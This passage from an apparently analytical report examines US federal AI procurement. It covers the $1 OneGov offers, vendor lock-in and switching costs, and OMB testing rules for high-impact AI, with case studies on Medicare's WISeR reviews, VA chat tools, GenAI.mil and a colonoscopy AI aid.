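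Anthropic's refusal does not show what it would do if a large share of its revenue were at stake, because the contract it gave up was worth at most about a day of its later sales. The government's other powers posed a greater danger. If the designation drove away customers who provide only 1% of Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $680 million a year, more than three times the contract's ceiling.

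OpenAI, the developer with the weaker finances, took the work, as the claim about financing pressure predicts. But two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI says it secured limits close to those Anthropic wanted. The pressure for wider use in this case came from the customer, which was not under financing pressure itself and could punish a supplier for refusing. Anthropic had other customers and enough cash to go to court. A small contractor whose only large customer was the Pentagon would have found it much harder to refuse.

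## One-dollar contracts and the cost of leaving them

Federal agencies used to negotiate separate contracts for the same software, often at different prices. In 2025 the GSA started bargaining for all of them through a programme called OneGov, which would make it the "one buyer" for government IT, as FedScoop put it. Developers made their $1 offers through OneGov. These offers are the clearest example of vendors using price to speed up public adoption, the fourth link in the chain. An agency that accepts one needs to know what it will cost to leave once its staff depend on the tool.

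### What the offers covered

GSA (2025) announced the first AI offer on 6 August 2025. Any federal agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, for $1 for a year. According to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, the earlier government price was $191 per user a year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Three other developers followed with offers within two months.

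| Developer | Opening offer | Original term | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | To September 2026 | 50% off usage, to December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | To September 2026, then one more month | 40% off usage, no minimum |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | One year | Two extensions, to February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | 18 months, to March 2027 | Still running |

FedScoop has reported Anthropic's price both as $1 per user and as $1 per agency. An agency with 50,000 staff would pay $50,000 at the first price and $1 at the second, and either amount is trivial. xAI's offer had the lowest price and the longest term when GSA (2025) announced it.

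The offers had limits. Agencies got unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models and features for only 60 days, according to TechRound. Google took only 20% off its cloud services, so agencies that built on them still had to pay. State governments could not use OpenAI's offer, so the $1 price could not have brought ChatGPT into state unemployment or Medicaid offices during the offer's first year.

The GSA says that AI offers saved the government about $1.4 billion and gave roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That is $400 per employee, more than the old price of two ChatGPT licences. Few agencies would have bought two chatbots for every employee, so much of the saving is probably money the government would not have spent. Birgit Smeltzer, a GSA official, argues in GovCIO Media's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement* that the total may miss some savings, because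 agencies could have used OneGov prices to bargain for their own contracts.

### What happened when the offers ran out

OpenAI moved first, agreeing in September 2026 to a 27-month deal that charges agencies for the tokens they use, at half the usual price, with no minimum order. "We launched OneGov AI deals because agencies wanted the ability to try new technologies," said Laura Stanton, then acting head of the GSA's buying arm, in the GSA announcement. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) reports that the company also dropped its $15 monthly licence fee per user and opened the same terms to state, local and tribal governments, which raised the number of eligible public employees to about 23 million.

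Anthropic's replacement deal came in late October. Agencies pay for usage at a 40% discount, again with no minimum (FedScoop, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). Google has kept its $0.47 price past two expiry dates (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

So the developer with the weakest finances was the first to start charging, and the one with the most profit from other businesses is still nearly giving its product away. That fits a version of the financing claim in which a developer that needs revenue cannot subsidize its product for long. But in that version, financing pressure ends the cheap offers, which should slow adoption. Three companies are also a very small sample, and Google may not have settled its new terms.

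With the switch to usage pricing, vendors also earn revenue from each extra question, whereas under a $1 deal each one cost them money. OpenAI's agreement includes training, webinars and a "Government Academy" to help public servants use the tools more.

*The next phase of government AI economics*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, warned agencies that subsidised pilots "are expiring as usage explodes". *Federal AI Contracts Face Higher Costs as Subsidies End* (Blake, 2026) reports that McKinsey expects agencies to move to commercial prices through 2027, just as they adopt agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and use five to 30 times as many tokens per task as a simple chatbot question. McKinsey advises agencies to budget at full prices and set hard spending limits. The firm sells this kind of advice, but the recommendation makes sense because higher prices and greater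 token use would both raise agencies' spending.

If 50,000 staff each use $2 worth of tokens a month after the discount, the agency pays $1.2 million a year. If a tenth of them switch entirely to agents that use 30 times as many tokens, the bill rises to $4.7 million, and that tenth accounts for more than three-quarters of it. McKinsey Quarterly reports a similar increase, with AI spending rising nearly fourfold when organisations move from isolated uses to organisation-wide adoption. It also reports that 93% of those surveyed had exceeded their AI budgets.

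Falling prices will offset part of this. According to Blake, McKinsey estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls roughly tenfold a year. That would more than offset a fivefold rise in tokens if the agency stayed with older models, but staff usually want the newest one.

Blake also writes that the major providers lose money on every query, which would mean that prices must eventually rise. But according to its accounts, Anthropic spends only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. A vendor with costs that low can offer a government half-price usage indefinitely and still cover the cost of serving it.

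### Why a vendor sells for a dollar

A switching cost is the money, time and disruption involved in changing suppliers. Software companies have long set low entry prices because they expect switching costs to keep customers from leaving later.

A hypothetical agency with 50,000 users pays $1 in the first year and then $20 per user a month, or $12 million a year. A rival charges $16, which would save the agency $2.4 million a year, but moving would cost $8 million. Perhaps $6 million of that is two hours of retraining for each user at $60 an hour, and the rest pays for a new security approval and for rebuilding shared prompts and links to other systems. The savings would cover the cost of moving after three years and four months, or after about three years and nine months if the agency discounts future savings at 5% a year.

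The same figures give the most that the current vendor can charge before the agency leaves:

highest price = rival's price + K / (12 × N × T)

K is the cost of moving, N the number of users and T the number of years over which the agency compares the two. Over three years, the most a vendor can charge before the agency should leave is $20.44, so the agency should stay with a vendor charging $20. Over five years the limit falls to $18.67, and the agency should leave. If officials look only one year ahead because of how their budget works, the vendor could charge up to $29.33. An agency that plans over a longer period is much harder to lock in, even if moving costs the same.

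The agency has not necessarily made a bad bargain. Over four years it would pay the first vendor $36 million, compared with $38.4 million if it had chosen the rival from the start. The totals are equal after five years, after which the $1 deal costs more. The agency loses if it stays much longer than that, or if the low first price keeps it from ever working out the later one.

For the vendor, the dollar price is an investment. If the agency would otherwise have paid the rival's price, the vendor gives up $9.6 million in the first year to earn an extra $2.4 million in each later year. It breaks even after four years of those payments, or after more than five if it discounts them at 10%. At a 25% discount rate, the vendor never breaks even. A company short of cash is normally badly placed to invest, so a vendor desperate for revenue should avoid such a deal.

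If the agency would otherwise have bought nothing, the vendor gives up only the cost of serving the users. At 15% of the normal price, that is $1.8 million, which the vendor recovers about two months into the second year. Investors may also reward the vendor for the new users before those users pay anything. These are better reasons for a developer short of cash to offer a dollar price, but they apply equally to a developer that has plenty.

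Investors' money makes such offers possible for a company like OpenAI, which loses money on its operations, but the sums are small. OpenAI says that more than one million government employees had access to ChatGPT under its earlier agreements. Even if each cost the full $191 a year to serve, the total would be less than 2% of the company's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. Google could pay for similar offers out of its advertising profits. Built In points to a motive all the developers share, which is to use cheap or free access to let cautious agencies see for themselves that a product is safe.

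Low prices also make testing cheaper. With a $1 licence, an agency could run a model on thousands of closed cases and compare its answers with the staff's, paying for little except staff time. Some agencies may have used the year that way, but the best-documented one went straight to general use.

### How hard it has been to leave

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025, four months after Anthropic's $1 offer. In October 2026, as the offer was about to end, the department announced plans to pay Anthropic for continued service without an open competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the department called Claude the only tool that could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis.

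Several companies sell all of those things. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, read the notice as an admission that the department depends on Claude. She called the use of a no-competition award questionable. The department's wording supports her, because it gave the requirement as "continuity of the existing Claude deployment," which no other company could meet.

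Tillipman thinks habit matters more here than technology. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, she describes "behavioral lock-in", in which staff stay with a tool because switching is a nuisance. She says she would cry if she had to delete the Claude account that holds her projects. In a March paper, she argued that agencies would lose their bargaining power by renewal.

Other evidence suggests that agencies can leave when they have to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), also part of HHS, started to move its internal chatbot Elsa from Claude to Google's Gemini after the president's order against Anthropic in February 2026. The Pentagon says it has moved most of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Neither agency has published the cost of switching. HHS also described its award as a stopgap until it holds a competition for several suppliers.

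The renewals went better than Tillipman feared. OpenAI and Anthropic still gave discounts of 50% and 40%, which suggests the government had some bargaining power left. The GSA could threaten to send millions of users to a rival, but an individual department whose staff had spent ten months building their work around one tool had much less leverage.

### Microsoft's free security upgrade

The federal government has accepted a free offer of this kind before. After cyberattacks linked to Russia, China and Iran in the early 2020s, the Biden administration asked large technology companies for help. Microsoft pledged $150 million of technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade, according to Dudley's ProPublica article *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026).

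ProPublica investigated that offer in 2024. Former Microsoft employees who worked on it said the company's consultants installed the upgrade knowing that agencies would find it costly and cumbersome to replace after the free period, and would then have to pay higher subscription fees. Microsoft replied that it was responding to an urgent government request and that no agency had to buy anything afterwards. Both accounts can be true, because agencies got better protection during a real emergency and Microsoft gained customers who were unlikely to leave.

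Although the precedent is good evidence about free offers, it is poor evidence about financing pressure, because Microsoft was one of the most profitable companies in the world when it made its offer. It may also overstate the risk of lock-in for AI. Security software runs on every computer in an agency and monitors its accounts and networks, so replacing it is slow and risky. An agency can replace a chatbot more easily, at least until it connects the chatbot to its case files.

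Dudley draws two further warnings from the government's move to cloud computing. One is that vendors pay the assessors who review their cloud software for the government's security program, which ProPublica calls a conflict of interest. Suppose an assessor earns $300,000 a year from each of ten clients. A harsh report would lose it one client, and being caught passing an unsafe product would lose it all ten. Leniency is then more profitable if the chance of being caught is below one in ten.

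That chance depends on how closely the government reviews the assessors' work. Dudley also warns that the small federal office that checks the security of cloud services was an early target of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. An agency that relies on a vendor's security approval therefore depends on an assessor with a commercial interest in the result and an office with fewer people to check it.

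The GSA could choose the assessors and pay them from a fund that all vendors pay into. It could also have a second firm repeat a random sample of assessments. The first change would remove the threat of losing a client, and the second would raise the chance of being caught.

### From drafting letters to deciding cases

A general chatbot has no fixed job, which weakens the strongest defence of the $1 deals, that they covered low-stakes office work. When an agency buys software that scores benefit claims, someone has to decide to use it on claims, but with a chatbot each employee makes that decision, perhaps without noticing.

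A caseworker might start by asking the chatbot to make a letter more polite. Next she pastes in a long medical file and asks for a summary. Later she asks whether the applicant seems to meet the rules and copies the answer into the file. The agency doesn't sign a contract, pay a new fee or hold a meeting at any of these steps. Federal rules require tests before AI influences decisions with serious effects on people, but the rules only help if a manager learns that the chatbot is now influencing such decisions.

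Pricing can make the change easier to miss. When each licence cost $191, a manager had to justify giving the tool to another team, but with no licence fee, nobody has to. A sudden rise in one office's token use could still prompt a question, but summarising one medical file costs so little that it may not stand out on a usage bill.

There is little public evidence that this spread has happened. OpenAI's announcement gives five examples of government use. The federal public health agency sped up literature reviews, a national laboratory built a preliminary model for fusion research, and Georgia's revenue department cut the time it takes to digitise a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes. North Carolina's treasurer searched for unclaimed property that might belong to residents, and government cyber defenders looked for software flaws. These uses go well beyond drafting emails, and some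 relate to individual people's money. The model did not decide a person's case in any of them, but a vendor would be unlikely to announce an example in which it did.

The FDA's Elsa is the nearest documented case. When the agency introduced it in June 2025, it said reviewers were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and choose high-priority inspection targets. Mistakes in either could affect patients' health. But Elsa launched two months before the first $1 deal, so the low price cannot have caused the launch. Officials wanted a general model in sensitive work and were ready to pay for it.

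In a Thomson Reuters study published in the summer of 2026, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. An agency that refused the $1 offer might therefore have had the same drift with consumer chatbots, with no record of it and with claimants' files on a system it did not control. An approved tool at least gives the agency logs. An inspector could sample those logs from a benefits office and count the questions about eligibility to check whether office chatbots are deciding cases.

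### Contract terms that make leaving cheaper

A buyer can most easily get better terms before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. Tillipman pointed out that federal purchasing rules already warn against below-cost entry prices. Their traditional remedy is to get a price commitment for as much of the programme as practical, so that a vendor cannot recover its early losses through later contracts.

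For AI, that would mean agreeing at the start on a dollar price for the years after the first. The OneGov offers left that price vague. Google's reseller told agencies only that they "must renew at a per user price". The newer deals offer a percentage discount, which gives agencies limited protection if the vendor raises its standard price. If that price doubled, an agency with a 50% discount would pay today's full price. A cap on the price per token would not limit the total bill either, because a new model may use more tokens for the same task. An agency can add a hard spending limit, as McKinsey advises, but this could cut off a chatbot partway through the month, which is tolerable only if staff can work without it.

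The right to export data would reduce the cost of moving. It should cover saved prompts, shared instructions, links to other systems and logs of past answers. If this right cut the hypothetical agency's moving cost from $8 million to $4 million, the highest price its vendor could charge, compared over three years, would fall from $20.44 to $18.22. The agency would save about $1.1 million a year on the $20 price without moving. But exported prompts may work less well on another model, and staff habits cannot be exported.

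The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals have no minimum order, so an agency can keep an account with each and pay only for what it uses. The main expense of using several suppliers is testing, because an error rate measured on one model is a poor guide to another's. The GSA's own shared platform, USAi, offers agencies models from several developers and was free at first. The GSA now charges for it, as Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, so even a public body with no investors began charging after a free period. According to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), the GSA intends to handle buying and testing for agencies that use the platform. Central tests could spare each agency the basic checks, but each would still need to try the models on its own cases.

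Before relying on a vendor for work that cannot stop, an agency should check how long the vendor could survive if sales fell. For the large developers, the published figures are reassuring for the next few years. The check is more useful for small firms, some of which now sell to the government directly. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes a Maryland company, unrelated to the GSA's platform despite its name, that has promised discounts until September 2028. An agency could ask such a firm for its accounts and for the right to take over the software if the firm fails. But strict financial tests would shut out small competitors and strengthen the largest vendors, when the other remedies are meant to make agencies less dependent on them.

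Financial checks would not have predicted the most serious interruptions so far. Anthropic had ample cash in June 2026 when the Commerce Department's order led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It restored them on 1 July (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). In September the Pentagon still listed the company as a supply-chain risk, while other departments kept using its models. The appeals court that upheld the listing read the supply-chain law broadly, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, so other suppliers could face the same treatment.

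Agencies therefore need a plan for losing a supplier overnight. Anthropic's government customers had two such scares within five months. Suppose the tool saves each of the 50,000 users half an hour per working day, and their time is worth $60 an hour. A two-week interruption would cost $15 million in lost time. Spending $500,000 a year to keep a second model tested and ready would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of such an interruption is above about 3%.

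Staff who lose a chatbot they used to write letters can write them themselves the next morning, and the lost time is easy to plan for. Losing a model that screens claims is harder to plan for if the people who used to screen them have left. The only quick replacement is then a second model, which will be safe only if the agency has already tested it on the same claims.

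## Were AI systems in health care, benefits and defence tested before use?

The US government has required its agencies to test their riskiest AI systems since March 2024, when President Biden's budget office issued the first such rules. President Trump's budget office replaced them with memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. The European Union wrote comparable duties into law but postponed most of them before they took effect.

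### What the American rules require

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the White House, calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. OMB's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, allocating care under public insurance, deciding who gets a benefit and identifying criminal suspects. A system is not exempt just because a person approves each decision.

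Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects real-world results and write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process. A reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal. If the agency cannot meet these conditions, it must stop using the system.

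These duties cover most of the four-part test for premature deployment. But OMB sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require agencies to publish their test results. An agency that cannot see inside a model may test it by asking questions and checking the answers, or it may give test data to the vendor and accept the vendor's results. Giving the vendor the data lets it prepare for the test, as happened with the 16 drug codes in health records software.

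The new memorandum gave agencies 365 days to comply, until 3 April 2026, which was 16 months after the December 2024 deadline in Biden's rules. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and certified by the agency's chief AI officer. The rules also do not cover intelligence agencies or AI that is part of a national security system. For other systems, the chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or obstruct critical operations.

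Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a law firm's summary, describes a companion memorandum, M-25-22, as a guide to acquiring AI responsibly. In the memorandum, OMB tells agencies to keep rights over their data and avoid dependence on one vendor. The rules apply to purchases that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025, two months after the first $1 offer.

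### How agencies complied

FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had met the AI risk management deadline. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the safety fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or stopped every use that fell short. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories and did not reply.

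Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one, at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, for a document search tool that the Energy Department had not classed as high-impact. More often, agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact, which ended the duty to test them. The Energy Department did this with two of Microsoft's Copilot products at another laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system.

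Some of these changes were probably right, since an assistant that drafts emails is not the basis for a decision about anyone. Reclassifying is also less work than seeking a waiver, which requires a risk assessment, yearly renewal and a report to OMB within 30 days. General chatbots are especially hard to track. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) directs agencies to report some widely used commercial AI in consolidated form, which could hide a caseworker's use of an office chatbot to judge eligibility.

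Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes what had changed:

- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used a translation tool built with Microsoft in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the previous inventory listed it as not yet deployed.
- ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool, in operation since September 2025, back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard entries.
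- The airport security agency started using a high-impact screening tool in June 2026 and recorded an appeal process as "not applicable".
- ICE retired its Hurricane Score, which rated from one to five how likely an immigrant was to abscond.

ICE began using the Hurricane Score in February 2019, years before AI developers signed today's computing contracts, so their financing cannot explain why ICE adopted it. The inventories are also only weak evidence of quality, because a completed field shows that an official described a test but not how many errors the test found.

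### Europe's postponement

The EU's AI Act requires risk management, accuracy checks and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including those that decide on public benefits, prioritise emergency patients or assess suspects. The requirements for these uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

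In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Sweden's prime minister had called for a delay the month before. The European Commission proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

Mistral depends on investors and has a reason to want fewer obstacles to sales. But most of the signatories do not train large models and would have wanted to avoid compliance costs whatever their debts. A European welfare office can now introduce an AI system in early 2027 without the checks that the Act would have required, although data-protection law still limits decisions made by software alone. The Act does not cover military uses.

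### What set the launch dates

Public records are detailed enough to compare four American deployments.

| Deployment | Vendor | How the vendor earns money | What set the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare's WISeR trial | Six technology companies | A share of the savings from refusals | A start date fixed by officials |
| Chat tools in veterans' hospitals | Microsoft, and the VA itself | Office software subscriptions | Staff demand and orders to remove barriers |
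| GenAI.mil | Google, then OpenAI and xAI | Defence contracts and discounted licences | A political order |
| Colonoscopy aids | Medical device companies | Sale or rental of equipment | Approval by a regulator |

Vendors did not set the launch date in any of these cases, but the payment formula in Medicare's trial gives them a financial stake in each decision.

### Medicare's treatment reviews

Medicare has traditionally paid most claims without a detailed check. Contractors manually review fewer than 1% of claims, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by the audit office of Congress. On 1 January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. For 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds,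 doctors can ask for approval in advance. If they don't, a reviewer checks the claim before Medicare pays. Six companies do the reviews using AI, and a clinician must confirm every refusal.

CMS had its own reasons to act. It cites an estimate that a quarter of US health spending is wasted, and by its figures Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, the health policy research group KFF expects only a modest effect in the first year, partly because the treatments make up a small share of Medicare spending.

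CMS launched the trial six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. It blamed changing requirements and too little time to test the process with doctors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained records of the warning through a lawsuit. EFF (2026) reports that CMS kept the launch date and that Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

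Patients in Ohio faced delays, although automatic approval should have protected them from wrongful refusals. Innovaccer's online portal was still not working on 5 February, a month after it was due to open. In March, one medical practice reported that some of its requests had been pending for more than six weeks and that patients had missed surgery. CMS threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer.

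*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to answer within three. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. CMS also questioned the pattern of refusals at Virtix Health, in Washington State, which refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Genzeon and Zyter later said they had largely fixed their problems.

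In Texas, reviewers approved 62% of early requests at the first attempt, according to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026). CMS chose these treatments because it suspected waste, and some requests probably lacked paperwork, so the other 38% were not necessarily errors. To measure the error rate, independent clinicians would have to judge a random sample of requests without knowing the company's decision. CMS has promised regular audits, but it started the trial without a measured error rate.

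CMS pays a company only for refusals that stand. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains that the payment starts from the treatment's average regional cost, to which CMS applies a discount, the company's payment rate and an adjustment for quality. The American Hospital Association puts the companies' share at 10% to 20% of the savings, according to HFMA, an association for health-care finance staff. The contractors that normally review Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their work, so they gain nothing from refusing a claim.

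CMS takes back a company's payment for a refusal when a doctor wins an appeal, and the company bears the cost of reviewing a request again. Poor quality scores, however, reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company earns $300 for each refusal that stands and correctly refuses 2,000 requests, for $600,000. It also wrongly refuses 500 requests, and doctors get half of those refusals reversed, at a cost to the company of $50 each. The wrongful refusals add $62,500 after those costs. If they trigger a 10% cut in the company's total pay, it loses $67,500 and ends up $5,000 worse off than if it had made no wrongful refusals. If it wrongly refuses 1,000 requests instead, they add $125,000 and the cut is $75,000, so it ends up $50,000 better off.

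A capped penalty discourages a few wrongful refusals but not a large number. CMS can also withhold all payment or end a company's agreement, which would be a much stronger deterrent. The clinicians who confirm refusals add some protection, although they work for the companies and may defer to the software.

Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company. Medicare's formal appeals begin only after it denies a claim, so a doctor who wants to appeal has to treat the patient first and risk not being paid. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. Senator Cantwell's office, which published the survey, also reported refusals that hospitals said did not match clinical criteria. Hanson notes that the warning letters do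 not establish that any patient permanently lost necessary care.

On the published evidence, CMS deployed WISeR prematurely. A vendor had warned CMS in writing that its own software had not been fully tested, and CMS had no error rate to compare with the old process. CMS could still end the trial easily because its usual contractors continue to process the claims. GAO ruled in May that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before starting. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July against taking up a repeal. The trial is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026, and a House committee has approved a ban on funding it.

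EFF and Hanson report nothing from the records that links the start date to a company's finances. Innovaccer is a private company backed by venture capital, so its investors presumably wanted growth. Yet it warned its customer that it was not ready, and it earned nothing from the requests it approved automatically. Competition may have mattered more than debt, because 66 companies had applied for the six places.

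### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The VA gives its clinicians two general chat tools that are allowed to handle patient records, its own VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with each other and found that 79 were clinical, most often for drafting notes or summarising a patient's care. Almost 11,000 people were active on one of the VA's internal AI forums over 90 days, but the VA has no way to measure how many clinicians use the tools for patient care.

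Microsoft includes Copilot Chat in its ordinary office subscriptions, so the VA could offer it to clinicians without a separate purchase that might have prompted a review. The VA did not class either tool as high-impact. Its leaders compared them to search engines and said that users were responsible for checking the answers. Unlike a search engine, these tools can write text that goes into a patient's record, where the next doctor may rely on it. The comparison still has some merit, because a doctor is responsible for any note she signs, however she drafted it.

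The VA classed its Ambient AI Scribe, a tool made for writing clinical notes, as high-impact, so the scribe had to pass tests before use. But a doctor could draft a similar note with an untested chat tool. The VA had judged the products by their intended purpose and missed how clinicians used them.

The VA cannot tell which notes AI helped to write, which makes it very hard to find out whether AI adds errors. Suppose 1% of ordinary notes contain a serious error, AI doubles that to 2% in the notes it helps write, and clinicians use it for one note in 20. The overall error rate would rise from 1% to 1.05%. If AI-assisted notes were labelled, a reviewer could reliably detect the doubling by checking about 2,300 notes of each kind. Without labels, the reviewer would have to compare about 640,000 notes from before the tools arrived with 640,000 from afterwards.

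The VA Office of Inspector General first raised the risk in a two-page memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Task & Purpose, a military news site, pointed out that the memo named no case in which a patient had been put at risk. That is little reassurance when nobody can trace the notes. Patients who want to challenge an error have the same difficulty, because they may not know that AI contributed to it.

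For clinical work, the tools pass the test on only one point, which is that doctors can stop using them at once and go back to writing their own notes. The VA has since brought patient-safety staff into its AI oversight and begun to set up a way to report AI-related incidents. It agreed, partly in principle, to the inspector general's three recommendations, which include considering whether the tools need the safeguards for high-impact systems. Clinicians can still use the tools in the meantime.

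FedScoop links the missing safeguards to the administration's push to remove barriers to AI. The VA's own eagerness also seems to have mattered, since the department built one of the tools, VA GPT, and ran training sessions on clinical uses. There is no evidence that financing pressure on a vendor played a part. Microsoft is very profitable, and the VA had no investors to satisfy.

### GenAI.mil

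On 9 December 2025 US defence staff found a message on their computers that read "I want YOU to use AI", with a link to a new website. Some feared hackers had broken into the network, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Later that day the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told them in a memo to "login, learn it, and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", although they had received no training or technical guidance.

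The Pentagon's GenAI.mil site opened with Google's Gemini and was available to about three million people. eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* traces the deployment to Google's 2025 defence contract. Google also sells the product to agencies at a discount through OneGov. Lopez reported in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that the department later added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

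The department did check the tools' security before launch. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that they were certified for sensitive but unclassified information. As with civilian cloud software, this certification is not evidence that the tools' answers are correct.

Most of the work that Hegseth described, such as writing documents and doing research, is low-stakes, so giving staff a chatbot for it is not premature deployment in the sense used here. Using the same chatbot to assess a target or decide on a soldier's medical discharge would be high-stakes, and no public record shows how often officers do this. A discharged soldier could appeal through the usual military process but might not know that a chatbot had contributed to the decision.

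Since March 2026, staff have also been able to build their own agents for unclassified work, according to *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026). An agent is easier to test than a general chatbot because its builder gives it a particular job. With three million possible builders, the department could not realistically inspect every agent, so it could require tests only for those that handle pay, medical or disciplinary cases.

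Senior government officials set the timing of the launch. The War Department (2025) presented it as part of the White House's AI Action Plan and said it wanted an "AI-first" workforce. The department started with Google, the developer under the least financing pressure, and later added OpenAI, which needs money more. This is the opposite of the order expected if financing pressure were driving deployment, although it may simply reflect which product was ready first.

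### A tool that passes

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer, and can easily miss some. AI aids mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves. These aids are among the VA's 90 deployed high-impact AI uses. The best known is GI Genius, which the device maker Medtronic sells and veterans' hospitals have used.

The FDA allowed GI Genius, an AI aid for colonoscopy, onto the US market in April 2021 after a randomised trial in Italy. The main analysis covered 263 patients having routine examinations. Doctors found laboratory-confirmed adenomas or cancers in 55.1% of patients examined with the aid and 42.0% of those examined without it, a gain of 13 patients in every 100. Because the analysis was small, the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 in every 100.

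The trial tested the device on the actual task and compared it with the process it was meant to improve. It also measured a drawback: doctors using the device removed slightly more harmless tissue. A laboratory checks the tissue doctors remove, which reveals false alarms. A patient can ask for a second examination, and the doctor can switch the device off and continue without it.

The weakest point is the difference in population, since American veterans are older and more often male than the Italian patients. But the task and the type of examination are the same, and OMB's rules require the VA to keep monitoring the results. On this evidence, the aid passes the four-part test.

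Medtronic has shareholders and wants sales as much as any AI vendor, but it could not legally sell GI Genius in the United States until the device's developer, Cosmo, had given the FDA evidence that it worked. Neither company could earn American revenue from it before then, so pressure to sell quickly would have been a reason to gather that evidence sooner. A company selling a general chatbot needs no such permission, even if doctors then use it to summarise a patient's history.

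GI Genius went on sale in Europe in October 2019, 18 months before it reached the United States. If the trial's result held at a hospital that performs 2,000 routine colonoscopies a year, doctors using the system would find growths in about 390 more patients over those 18 months. Most of these growths, called adenomas, never become cancer, and a later examination would catch many of the rest, so the wait did some harm to patients, but far less than that number suggests.

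## Public systems that failed without investor pressure on the vendor

Officials chose the launch dates of Medicare's treatment reviews and the Pentagon's chatbot site, and vendors' finances did not visibly affect either date. Governments may therefore rush deployment for their own reasons, such as saving money or winning political credit. Australia and Michigan both automated the recovery of benefit payments in the decade before the AI boom, without a vendor under stock market pressure. Both governments accused many people who owed nothing.

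### Australia's Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services designed a scheme to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The minister for social services proposed it as a budget measure, so the government counted on the money before collecting it. According to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it began that year as a pilot and grew in later budgets. The government hoped to save billions of dollars.

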